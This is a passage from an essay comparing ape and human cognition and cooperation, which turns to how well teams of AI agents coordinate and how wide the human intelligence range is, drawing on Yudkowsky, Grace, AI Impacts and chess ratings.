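Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli nevertheless think that human and animal minds differ in kind. In their 2008 paper *Darwin's mistake*, they argued that many animals perceive relations between things, such as one stick being longer than another, but only humans reason about relations in the abstract. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key looks nothing like a password. In their view, this ability also underlies human thinking about hidden causes and other minds.

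The difficulty in testing the claim is that animals can often succeed by a simpler route. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to tell a display of 16 identical pictures from a display of 16 different ones, which looks like a grasp of "same" and "different". But their performance drops as the number of pictures falls. Penn and colleagues think the animals respond to the amount of variety on the screen, which one can measure as entropy:

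entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the display that each kind of picture takes up. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits, two different pictures have only 1, and identical pictures have 0 however many there are. An animal that judges variety will find a pair of different pictures hard to tell from a pair of identical ones. A person who understands "different" will usually find it easy.

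In a harder test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose between another identical pair, BB, and a mixed pair, CD. The correct choice, BB, has no objects in common with AA, only the relation of sameness. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees could pass this test if they had already learned to associate tokens with "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues doubt that even this test requires abstract reasoning, since an animal could pass by comparing how varied each pair is.

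If the tokens did make the difference, part of what looks like an innate human ability may come from having words for relations. The apes still seem to need far more help than people do. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) also reports that chimpanzees are less proficient with the symmetry of symbols, so a chimpanzee that has learned to pick the symbol for a colour may not pick the colour when it sees the symbol.

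De Waal rejects any break between human and animal minds. In his book extract, he quotes the psychologist Marc Hauser's guess that the gap between human and chimpanzee cognition is greater than the gap between a chimpanzee's and a beetle's. He calls such views "Neo-Creationism" because they accept that evolution shaped the human body but make an exception for the mind. The label is unfair to Penn and colleagues, who propose an evolved difference in how brains represent relations. Evolution modifies existing structures, but a modest change to a brain could still make a new kind of thought possible.

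A difference in kind between chimpanzee and human cognition would support premise 3, because it would make individual cognition more important to human power. But it would also weaken the chimpanzee-human argument, because it would mean that the cognitive gain was not small and that humans may have made it by crossing a one-time threshold.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

De Waal's main complaint is about method. In his own laboratory, capuchin monkeys kept doing badly at recognizing faces on one day of the week, until the researchers noticed that a fidgety student volunteer was making them nervous. He thinks scientists look hard for such problems when an animal does well and much less hard when humans come out ahead. In *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, a letter to the journal *Science*, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) criticized the toddler study because the children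 dealt with an adult of their own species while a parent sat with them, whereas the apes dealt with a member of another species, often through mesh.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) makes the most detailed case. The paper examines nine well-known studies that directly compared apes with children, including the toddler study. In all nine, the apes were in cages and the children were not, the children had far more experience of human gestures, and the researchers recruited and tested the two groups differently. In eight, the two groups' ages did not overlap. The paper compares this to early American intelligence tests, on which recent immigrants did worse than people who had lived in the country longer. The newcomers did worse because they knew less English and less about American customs, but some psychologists attributed their scores to a decline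 in the quality of immigrants.

A change in procedure can remove an apparent species difference. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-old children pointed at a toy that was out of reach, while every ape first walked as close as it could to the food it wanted. But the food was six metres away, and the toys were less than two metres away. When Leavens and other researchers offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used for the children, roughly half signalled from where they were.

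Experience also affects how well children and apes understand pointing. Children need about nine months of life among people before they follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice that to follow one to something behind them, but researchers have often tested apes after a few minutes' exposure to the gesture. In another of the nine studies, the two apes raised by people understood pointing about as well as the children did. Two apes is a very small sample, but Leavens and colleagues add that every ape raised in close contact with people has learned to point.

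Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. An ape's boldness also did not predict its social scores. Tomasello and Call (2008), replying to similar criticism from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, say that experiments have ruled out most of the supposed distortions. They find no evidence that captive apes have weaker cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have stronger ones. But this last point helps their critics, because if human company improves an ape's abilities, children who have had it all their lives start with an advantage.

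The critics are right that nobody knows how much of the social gap is inherited, though it would be surprising if none of it were. Leavens and colleagues themselves accept one true species difference: apes raised in human homes, hearing much the same speech as a child, never learn to speak more than a little, although some learn signs. They also argue that researchers cannot observe mental states, so no test could prove that a child passes by understanding other minds. That may be a good reason for caution in psychology, but it matters less here, because a species' power depends on what its members can do, not on which mental process lets them do it.

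### Why toddlers say little about adults

Unfair treatment in tests makes apes look less able than they are, but comparing them with toddlers makes the gap between apes and humans look smaller than it is. Herrmann and colleagues chose children aged two and a half because reading and schooling had not yet changed how they thought. Most human mental growth happens after that age, while many of the chimpanzees were already adults.

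Comparing the species at a single age can be misleading, as working memory illustrates. Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items, which a child can do by the age of four or five, while human capacity keeps growing until around puberty and reaches about seven. Researchers who compared the species when the children were four or five would find a tie, but ten years later the humans would hold more than three times as much as the chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tests in the toddler study may likewise just reflect the age at which children's growing ability matches the chimpanzees' flat one. Younger children would probably have done worse than the chimpanzees and older ones better.

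Testing adults creates a different problem, because adults have learned techniques such as counting. In the task on adding quantities, the chimpanzees slightly outperformed the children, but any adult who could count would get nearly everything right. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported testing the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could match a row of objects while they could see it, but they made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. Their brains were no different from those of people who can count, but they lacked number words, an invention that lets people keep exact quantities in mind.

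Something similar seems to happen with spatial orientation. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study in which young children preferred to orient themselves much as great apes do, while older children followed their own culture's custom. Even Ayumu's test depended on numerals, a human invention whose order somebody had to teach him.

No one can measure how an adult would perform without learned tools such as language and counting. An adult who has learned to count cannot forget how, and a child who grew up without language would also have grown up without normal care, which harms development in other ways. An adult's score therefore always reflects both what the brain could do by itself and what other people have added to it. The two may not be separable, because having words for "same" and "different" may change how a person reasons about problems that involve no words.

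### What the tests say about premise 3

Premise 3 of the chimpanzee-human argument is that cognition explains the difference in power. The tests support this premise if "cognition" includes learning from others. The measured gap is widest in that ability, and it appears before children start school. The tests also suggest that humans are better at inferring hidden causes, holding several things in mind and reasoning about relations, so social learning is probably not the only difference. They give little support to the view that humans owe their power to raw problem-solving alone.

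The tests are even less help in establishing the size of the cognitive gain, which the argument needs to support any conclusion about returns to intelligence. A writer can make the gain look small by citing the toddlers' tie on physical tasks, or huge by citing what educated adults do, but neither measures the unaided adult mind. The percentages also have no common scale, so a human score twice as high as a chimpanzee's does not mean a mind twice as powerful.

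The most informative study would follow chimpanzees and people from infancy to adulthood and give them new problems every year. A touchscreen or a box would present the problems without words, and both species would get the same amount of practice. The people would come from several societies, including some whose languages have few number words. Computer-controlled opponents could replace the human tester in some social tasks. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025) have already used two such opponents with 15 chimpanzees in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*

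At each age, some participants would work alone, some would first watch a skilled demonstrator, and some would start from the best solution that earlier participants had reached. Suppose that after 20 hours, 60 percent of human adults and 20 percent of chimpanzees working alone solved a problem, compared with 95 and 35 percent of those who saw a demonstration. The human lead would be 40 points without a demonstration and 60 with one, so most of the lead would exist without any help. If the lead were 5 points without a demonstration and 60 with one, Boyd and colleagues' account would look much stronger. People working alone would still use habits of thought they had learned from others, so even the 40-point lead would set only an upper limit on what the unaided brain contributes.

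To match the two species' upbringing, people would have to raise chimpanzees as they raise children. Researchers have done this, but some of the apes, cut off from their own kind, fared very badly. Leavens and colleagues report that many scientists now consider the practice unethical. The best available substitute is to test the few remaining apes that grew up with people in earlier studies, and their number is shrinking.

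## What experiments show about cooperation in apes and humans

The decisive human advantage may be the ability to act together, since no individual could run a court or build a power station alone. Tests of one ape or one person at a time cannot show what a group can do. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, argues that people stand out more for coordinating with other minds than for reading them. On his account, this capacity, which he calls *shared intentionality*, begins with joint attention and develops into joint goals in which each partner has a role. Norms and institutions later extend it to whole groups.

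### Joint attention

Two people have *joint attention* when they attend to the same thing and each knows that the other knows it. In an experiment by Wolf and Tomasello, apes and children watched a video beside an adult. Children later stayed closer to the adult if the adult had looked at them just as the video began, which let them know they were watching together. The look did not affect how close the apes stayed.

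Joint attention makes it easier to cooperate with strangers. Someone who looks at a passer-by and points to one end of a heavy log can get help lifting it, even if the two speak different languages.

Apes usually do badly when a person points to hidden food. Tomasello thinks this is because they don't infer that the person wants to inform them. Alicia Melis, who ran several of the experiments he relies on, now has evidence against that explanation. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026), nine sanctuary chimpanzees chose between two boxes, one of which held tools for getting food. When the experimenter pointed silently, they chose correctly 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the experimenter also called the animal's name and imitated chimpanzee food grunts, they were right 73 percent of the time.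 With grunts and a gaze but no pointing, they were right only 46 percent of the time.

In similar tests, children score 64 percent at 14 months and 77 percent at 18 months. The chimpanzees may therefore understand a helpful gesture but seldom look for one. That would be a smaller difference from humans than Tomasello proposes. It could still matter a great deal, because partners who rarely attend to each other's signals will struggle to plan anything together.

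### Joint goals and roles

Partners have a *joint goal* when each wants the same result and wants the other to want it too. Shona Duguid and colleagues tested how chimpanzees start working toward one. Two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared, and they could get the bananas only if both left the raisins. Usually one went and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard to see each other. The chimpanzees never called or gestured before leaving the raisins, whereas children often called or gestured first.

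Suppose the raisins are worth 1, and the bananas are worth 4 to each animal if both come and nothing if only one does. Going first is then the better choice only if the partner is more than 25 percent likely to follow. An animal may be confident of this with an old companion but not with a stranger. Two people can talk first and agree to go.

In another of Duguid's experiments, both partners had to choose the same box from several. Pairs of chimpanzees eventually settled on one box, but with new partners they took just as long to agree. Children got faster with each new partner, presumably because they had learned that the aim was to match. This is some of the most useful evidence for Tomasello's account, because large societies need skills that transfer to new partners.

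Norms extend the same arrangement to people who have made no agreement with each other. A customer knows what a shopkeeper must do even if they have never met, and bystanders may object if the shopkeeper cheats. Tomasello suggests, as one possible evolutionary story, that early humans had to forage together or starve, and that they chose good cooperators as partners, so selection favoured the skills needed to cooperate.

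### When a partner stops

If two partners have a joint goal, one should object when the other stops. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested this with 32 children aged 18 or 24 months and three young chimpanzees raised by people. Two of the four tasks produced a reward, including one in which a tube opened only if both partners pulled. The other two were games, such as bouncing a block on a trampoline that collapsed unless both partners held it. Partway through, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds.

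Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, by pointing, speaking or offering him his handle. The chimpanzees never did in 22 interruptions, even when they wanted the food. They mostly tried the task alone or gave up. They also ignored the trampoline, whereas 30 of the children tried to put a toy back into the apparatus after getting it out, apparently to play again.

Three animals is a very small sample. Even if half of all young chimpanzees would try to bring a partner back, there is a one in eight chance that none of the three would. These three were also only 33 to 51 months old. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 23 apes of different ages. The adult apes had to hold back their strength to keep the game going. After a few pulls,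 the experimenter dropped the hose and stood still.

| Participants | Tried at least once to restart | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children, 18–24 months (Warneken and colleagues) | 32 of 32 | 60–64% |
| Young chimpanzees (Warneken and colleagues) | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Infant bonobos (Heesen and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | 34% |
| Adult bonobos (Heesen and colleagues) | 11 of 13 | 56% |
| Adult chimpanzees (Heesen and colleagues) | 5 of 5 | 74% |

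The two teams used different games and counted slightly different behaviour, so the table cannot be used to rank apes against children. It does suggest that the original chimpanzees' youth affected the result. Heesen and colleagues ran no comparison without a game beforehand, so they warn that their apes might have signalled to any person standing nearby. But the adults often handed back the hose or shook it, which looks like an attempt to continue that particular game.

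Chimpanzees and bonobos also returned to the same partner after an interruption to grooming or play, according to *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*. They usually continued grooming the same part of the body or playing the same kind of game. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that they exchanged looks and signals before starting and before leaving these activities.

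Responding to similar observations of bonobos, Tomasello argues that an ape may go back simply because it enjoys being groomed. Commitment becomes evident when keeping it requires some sacrifice. In an experiment by Julia Greenberg and colleagues, when one of two chimpanzees working together got its food halfway through the task, it nearly always took the food and left. Children in the same position kept working until their partner had a reward too. This result supports Tomasello's account better than the trampoline task does, because the partner who already had a reward gained no further reward by staying.

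### Sharing what partners produce

People are more willing to work together if they expect a fair share. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) arranged for one child in a pair to end up with three marbles and the other with one. In some pairs, the children had pulled a single rope together to get the marbles. In other pairs, each child had pulled a separate rope, or the marbles were already there.

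Three-year-olds were more likely to hand over a marble after working together. To rule out that they were sharing only to keep a partner for the next round, the researchers ran a version in which the children knew they would play only once. The child who had more marbles evened them out in 75 percent of pairs that had worked together and 25 percent of pairs that had worked side by side. That version used only 24 pairs, but two other experiments, one of them larger, found the same tendency in three-year-olds.

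The chimpanzee version used grapes and a see-saw that could send a fallen grape to either partner. In the first of three experiments, the unlucky partner took the grape in 63 percent of trials, and the lucky one never tipped it to its partner. When only the lucky chimpanzee could work the see-saw, it kept the grape 98 percent of the time. When it could no longer get the grape for itself, it gave the grape to its partner in 17 percent of trials. Working together did not make sharing significantly more likely in any of the three experiments.

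The comparison is not quite equal, because giving up food may be harder than giving up a marble. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, a review of evidence against Tomasello's theory, also describes an experiment in which chimpanzees begged more after working together and got more food as a result, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to the review, chimpanzees mostly beg from animals they are close to, so pairs chosen by researchers may share less than pairs that form on their own.

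### Choosing partners freely

For *How chimpanzees cooperate in a competitive world* (2016), Malini Suchak and colleagues placed an apparatus beside the outdoor enclosure of 11 chimpanzees and let any of them approach. In half of the sessions, two animals had to work together to pull in food, and in the other half, three did. The chimpanzees had no training, according to *Ape duos and trios* (Suchak, Eppley and colleagues, 2014), yet they succeeded 3,565 times in 94 hours, or about 38 times an hour. *Chimpanzees lend each other a helping hand*, in Cosmos, reports only about 600 competitive interactions.

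In Emory University's *Chimpanzees choose cooperation over competition* (2016), the chimpanzees protested against thieves and refused to work near freeloaders, and in 14 cases a dominant animal intervened on another's behalf. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* reports that a newly formed group of 15 did less well, so familiarity seems to have helped.

In their reply, *How chimpanzees cooperate*, Schmidt and Tomasello (2016) argue that the apparatus removed the usual obstacles to cooperation. No chimpanzee could get food alone, and the researchers had already divided the food, so a dominant animal could not easily take everything. More than half of the attempts to freeload succeeded. An animal that intervened might have wanted the food for itself.

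Suchak's experiment shows that chimpanzees can cooperate often and keep competition under control when the rewards are already divided. It does not show that they could agree on how to divide the rewards, or that they enforce rules on behalf of the group. People do both through markets and courts, even with others they may never meet again.

### Cooperation between groups

*Characterization of Pan social systems reveals in-group/out-group distinction and out-group tolerance* (Samuni, Langergraber and Surbeck, 2022) reports that relations between neighbouring chimpanzee groups are mostly hostile, which limits what the groups can learn from each other. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they behave quite differently. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Samuni and Surbeck recorded grooming, alliances and food sharing in the Democratic Republic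 of Congo over two years. According to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*, about 16 percent of alliances to attack another bonobo and 6 percent of food sharing involved animals from different groups. Only one in seven animals that shared food with the other group had the favour returned. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with similarly cooperative outsiders.

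According to *Love thy neighbor* (2023), Samuni and Surbeck conclude that cooperation between groups can begin without culture or social norms. However, few animals take part in the alliances that form when bonobo groups meet, according to *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025).

Tolerance can also break down. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describe how four females and a male from one community attacked a female from another in August 2024. Members of the attackers' community then carried off the victim's 52-day-old daughter, who died the next day. Observers saw no bonobo attack the infant during the assault, and one of the female attackers later cared for her, so the death was probably unintended. This was a single event between communities that met regularly.

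Bonobos are a problem for any account that attributes human power to friendliness towards outsiders, because they are friendlier to their neighbours than chimpanzees are but have no more control over their surroundings. Samuni, Connor and colleagues (2026) point out in *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins about the evolution* that Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins also cooperate across groups. Peaceful contact probably brings much more power to a species whose neighbours have techniques worth learning.

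### From pairs to states and markets

Shared intentionality cannot by itself explain states and markets. Children show it before age three, and people have presumably had it for as long as there have been modern humans, about 300,000 years. The first states are only about 5,000 years old, so something other than a new mental ability must explain why they appeared so late.

The number of relationships is one obstacle to cooperation in large groups. A community of 50 chimpanzees contains 1,225 possible pairs, while a city of a million people contains about 500 billion. Nobody in the city can know from experience alone whom to trust.

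Norms reduce the need for that experience. Suppose that cooperating earns each partner 3 at every meeting, while cheating earns 5 once and ends the relationship. If the chance of another meeting is always *w*, cooperating pays better when

3/(1 − *w*) > 5, which means *w* > 0.4

Strangers who will never meet again (*w* = 0) do better by cheating. But if other people catch 60 percent of cheats and fine them 4, cheating earns 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6 on average, less than the 3 from cooperating, even between strangers. In the experiments that *Social modulation of decision-making* reviews, people paid to punish players who had cheated somebody else, and punished more severely when the victim had cooperated.

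Writing extends enforcement beyond the people who saw what happened. A written contract records who owes what after the witnesses have died, and a written law helps officials in distant towns treat the same offence in the same way. In trade, buyers and sellers need not even share a goal. Someone who buys a copper pan and the miner who dug the copper know nothing about each other's plans. They depend on common rules about money and property, and the miner can learn from prices when people want more copper. Much large-scale cooperation therefore requires less mutual understanding than two toddlers need to play with a trampoline together, provided that the rules already exist.

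### Whether copies of an AI need shared intentionality

Apes and people have to infer what a partner wants and knows. Copies of one AI system start with identical training, and developers can give them all the same goal. This might let AI systems cooperate without the long evolution of shared intentionality, but copying solves only part of the problem of cooperation.

Copies with identical training can still have different tasks. For example, a copy negotiating for a buyer and one negotiating for a seller have opposed instructions. Copies also learn different things once they start work, because each reads different files, so they have to share what they find.

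Identical copies would do very well in Duguid's game, since each could expect the other to choose the same box, but their similarity can make it harder to divide work. If ten copies each picked one of ten different jobs at random, the chance that nobody picked a particular job would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so on average more than a third of the jobs would go undone. If the copies all reasoned identically, they might all pick the same job. They need a list that assigns the jobs, which is closer to an institution than to a shared mind.

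### How well groups of AI agents coordinate

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these difficulties are real. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests what happens when each agent holds only part of the information a task requires. It compares the success rate of a team of *k* agents with that of one agent that has everything:

coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate)/(single agent's success rate)

If the single agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and the team 20 percent, the team loses 75 percent of the single agent's performance. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 percent, and teams of 50 lost 80 to 100 percent on the harder tasks. The agents usually gathered the information but failed to combine it.

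*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds that even two agents do worse together on problems that either could solve alone. They fail to establish what they both know, ask for missing information, or use the answers they get, and they sometimes invent facts that neither had stated. Simple changes to their instructions reduced the losses, which suggests that the agents had much of the necessary ability but weren't using it. The same may be true of Melis's chimpanzees, which followed pointing once someone had called their names.

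Teams of AI agents have similar problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who tested seven popular designs for such teams on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent. Poorly specified roles and tasks caused about 42 percent of the failures, and misunderstandings between agents caused about 37 percent. Clear roles and standard procedures help, but *ToMAS* (2026) reports that agents still lose track of what the others know, intend or are responsible for. Keeping track of these things looks much like the ability that Tomasello considers central to human cooperation.

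Larger teams do not necessarily do better. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) attributes this to agents producing chains of proposals and objections faster than the group can combine them. If each of 128 agents sends one message to every other agent, a single round produces 16,256 messages.

A newer design avoids much of this. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, describes a system in which agents coordinate through a shared medium instead of a manager or direct messages. On four kinds of task, the system beat the alternatives while using less computing power, kept improving with up to 128 agents, and kept working when some agents dropped out. These results are compatible with the heavy losses in *Silo-Bench* because the tasks differ. *Silo-Bench* deliberately gives each agent only part of what it needs, whereas each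 agent could evidently attempt Meta's tasks alone, since agents in one comparison group did not communicate at all.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that most comparisons between designs cannot separate the effect of better organization from that of giving agents more information. Even so, the progress so far resembles the human history of records and rules more than the evolution of a new social instinct. Engineers can rewrite an agent's instructions or its shared workspace in days, while human institutions took thousands of years to develop. A team of AI agents could therefore become much more capable without any improvement in the underlying model, and developers who test only one copy at a time would not notice.

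## How wide the human range is: the "village idiot to Einstein" chart

As individual AI agents improve, how much warning people get before one outdoes them depends partly on how wide the range of human intelligence is. Yudkowsky thought this range was extremely narrow, and he illustrated the idea with a chart in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*.

The chart is a line along which intelligence increases from left to right. A mouse and a chimpanzee are near the left end, followed by a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, who are almost at the same point. The line then continues far to the right. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the everyday scale, on which the village idiot and Einstein are at opposite ends because people deal only with other people.

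The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the chart. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that part of the line for minds such as a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. He admitted that he got the idea from science fiction, which is not evidence.

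In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a version of the chart to argue that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical timeline in which AI matches a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

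Yudkowsky places the two men close together because humans share one brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he regards any genetic differences between them as minor adjustments to that design. The list of parts is weak support, since mice have all three, as a commenter pointed out on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. Evolutionary time is better support. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, while the least and most capable people belong to one interbreeding species and may even be siblings.

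### A line without a unit

The chart shows an order but has no unit, so the distances on it have no definite meaning. Another commenter asked whether Einstein was 20 percent, three times or ten times smarter than an ordinary person, and noted that each answer could be correct on some scale.

Even with a unit, the spacing depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. Slate Star Codex uses the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. The quotient is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a fivefold increase against a threefold one), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

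Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, pointed out in the comments on Overcoming Bias that the line could show either how much design effort it takes to build each mind or what each mind can accomplish. She thought chimpanzees were obviously much further from humans than humans are from one another in design effort. She found this less obvious for accomplishment, especially if one compares differences in technological innovation instead of ratios.

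The invented numbers below show how much the two scales could differ. Design effort is in arbitrary units, and accomplishment is the number of problems each mind can solve from a very large set. The last column gives that number as a power of ten, so equal steps represent equal ratios.

| Mind | Design effort | Problems solved | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| Least capable adult | 990 | 10 | 1 |
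| Average adult | 995 | 100 | 2 |
| Einstein | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| **Human range as a share of the distance from chimpanzee to Einstein** | 10% | 99% | 67% |

Yudkowsky's chart and Hofstadter's objection could therefore both be right about the same four minds. This would also fit the chimpanzee-human argument, because small changes in design would produce enormous gains in accomplishment even among people. In the table, the last five units of design effort add 900 solved problems, while the 90 units between the chimpanzee and the least capable adult add only nine.

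Yudkowsky accepted Salamon's distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ so much. He replied that anyone can stretch the gap between two people by choosing a biased measure, such as the number of times each has invented general relativity. He wanted a scale that would seem natural to a nonhuman observer and would measure the mind rather than its achievements. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum while the other was free to do physics, only the second would achieve much, but their minds would be equally good.

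He added a thought experiment in which a virus kills so many highly intelligent people that the whole curve moves down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists because schools would pick out the brightest remaining children and train them. This is a fair point about opportunity, but progress on the hardest problems in physics could slow greatly if they need people more than three standard deviations above today's average. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 is above that level. After the virus, only about one in 31,600 would be, making such people 43 times as rare.

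A third commenter suggested that people differ little in what they learn without lessons, such as their native language, but enormously in deliberate reasoning. If so, Yudkowsky's chart may be about right for untaught abilities but badly wrong for deliberate reasoning, which science and engineering depend on heavily.

### Broken parts

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, disputed that similarity between brains implies rapid AI progress. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's work, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already gone into it. But an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries of engineering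 away from a rocket car.

The most capable people may likewise have better-working copies of the same design that everyone has. In that case, the small difference between two human brains shows how easy it is to break a good mind, and we can't infer from it how easy it is to build one. Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI reached the level of a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon reach the level of a living one.

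Harmful mutations alone could produce a wide range of ability. Suppose each child has one new mutation that impairs thinking, and each such mutation lowers a person's expected number of children by 1 percent. Mutations accumulate until selection removes them as fast as they arrive, at about 1/0.01, or 100, per person. By chance, some people will carry 80 and others 120. This spread would exist whether the next improvement to the human brain was easy to design or nearly impossible, so we can't infer how hard that improvement is from the variation.

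Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a narrow range but doesn't prove that the range is wide. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered whether this impression might be wrong. If mice scored 10 on some scale, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, an AI starting from zero and gaining four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and need another 45 to match Einstein.

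Alexander also saw bad news in this picture. If humans are that far above chimpanzees, evolution produced an enormous gain in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once a mind has enough of it. A wide human range would give people more time while AI passed through it, but it would also be a reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond that range.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects direct evidence of how much people's performance varies. In 1957 William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

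However, output can vary far more than the abilities behind it. If a paper requires six skills and a researcher's output is proportional to the product of those skills, someone who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). AI Impacts acknowledges that learning may also explain some of these gaps. The gaps are good evidence that accomplishment varies widely, but much weaker evidence of how much minds differ.

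### Decades in the human range

Another way to measure the human range is by how long AI programs took to cross it. If the range were as narrow as it looks on the chart, programs should have gone from beating beginners to beating champions almost at once. AI Impacts has estimated how long this took on several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top or expert human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
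| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of the dates are rough. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs had overtaken beginners by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers the level of an early IBM program partly from a report that IBM's share price rose 15 points after shareholders saw the program play. Its end date is the year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

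StarCraft is a fast strategy video game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the date when programs reached beginner level on conversations with people who write them. A 2018 program beat a strong professional, though not the best in the world. How it compares with human players depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than a human can.

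Labelling photographs may be the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at 81 percent, the median score of five people who tried the task. A 2012 program scored 84.7 percent, and a 2015 program scored 95.5 percent, just above the 94.9 percent scored by the better of two trained people. The top of the human range is unknown, however, because few people practise this task and a gifted person might score higher after years of training. By contrast, programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, began just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

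Programs sometimes crossed the top of the range much faster than the rest of it. Alexander recalls that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. In March 2016, one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. People who started paying attention only when the programs reached professional level would have seen something very like what Bostrom predicted.

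### Chess

Chess has the best data because players have ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Vinding's essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* gives about 800 for a novice and 2000 to 2199 for an "expert". The highest-rated player in December 2026 is the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. His 2804 points are his lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and his record is 2882.

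| Pairing | Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (800) against expert (2000) | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| Expert (2000) against Carlsen (2804) | 804 | 1% |
| Novice (800) against Carlsen (2804) | 2,004 | 0.001% |

A novice could therefore expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against Carlsen. Much of that gap comes from practice, which can separate two people whose brains are equally good.

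AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, based on a diagram that cites no source. It puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. Vinding adds that computers became about a million times as powerful between the first computer win over a novice and Deep Blue's win. That is about 20 doublings, or roughly 100 rating points per doubling, though better software also contributed.

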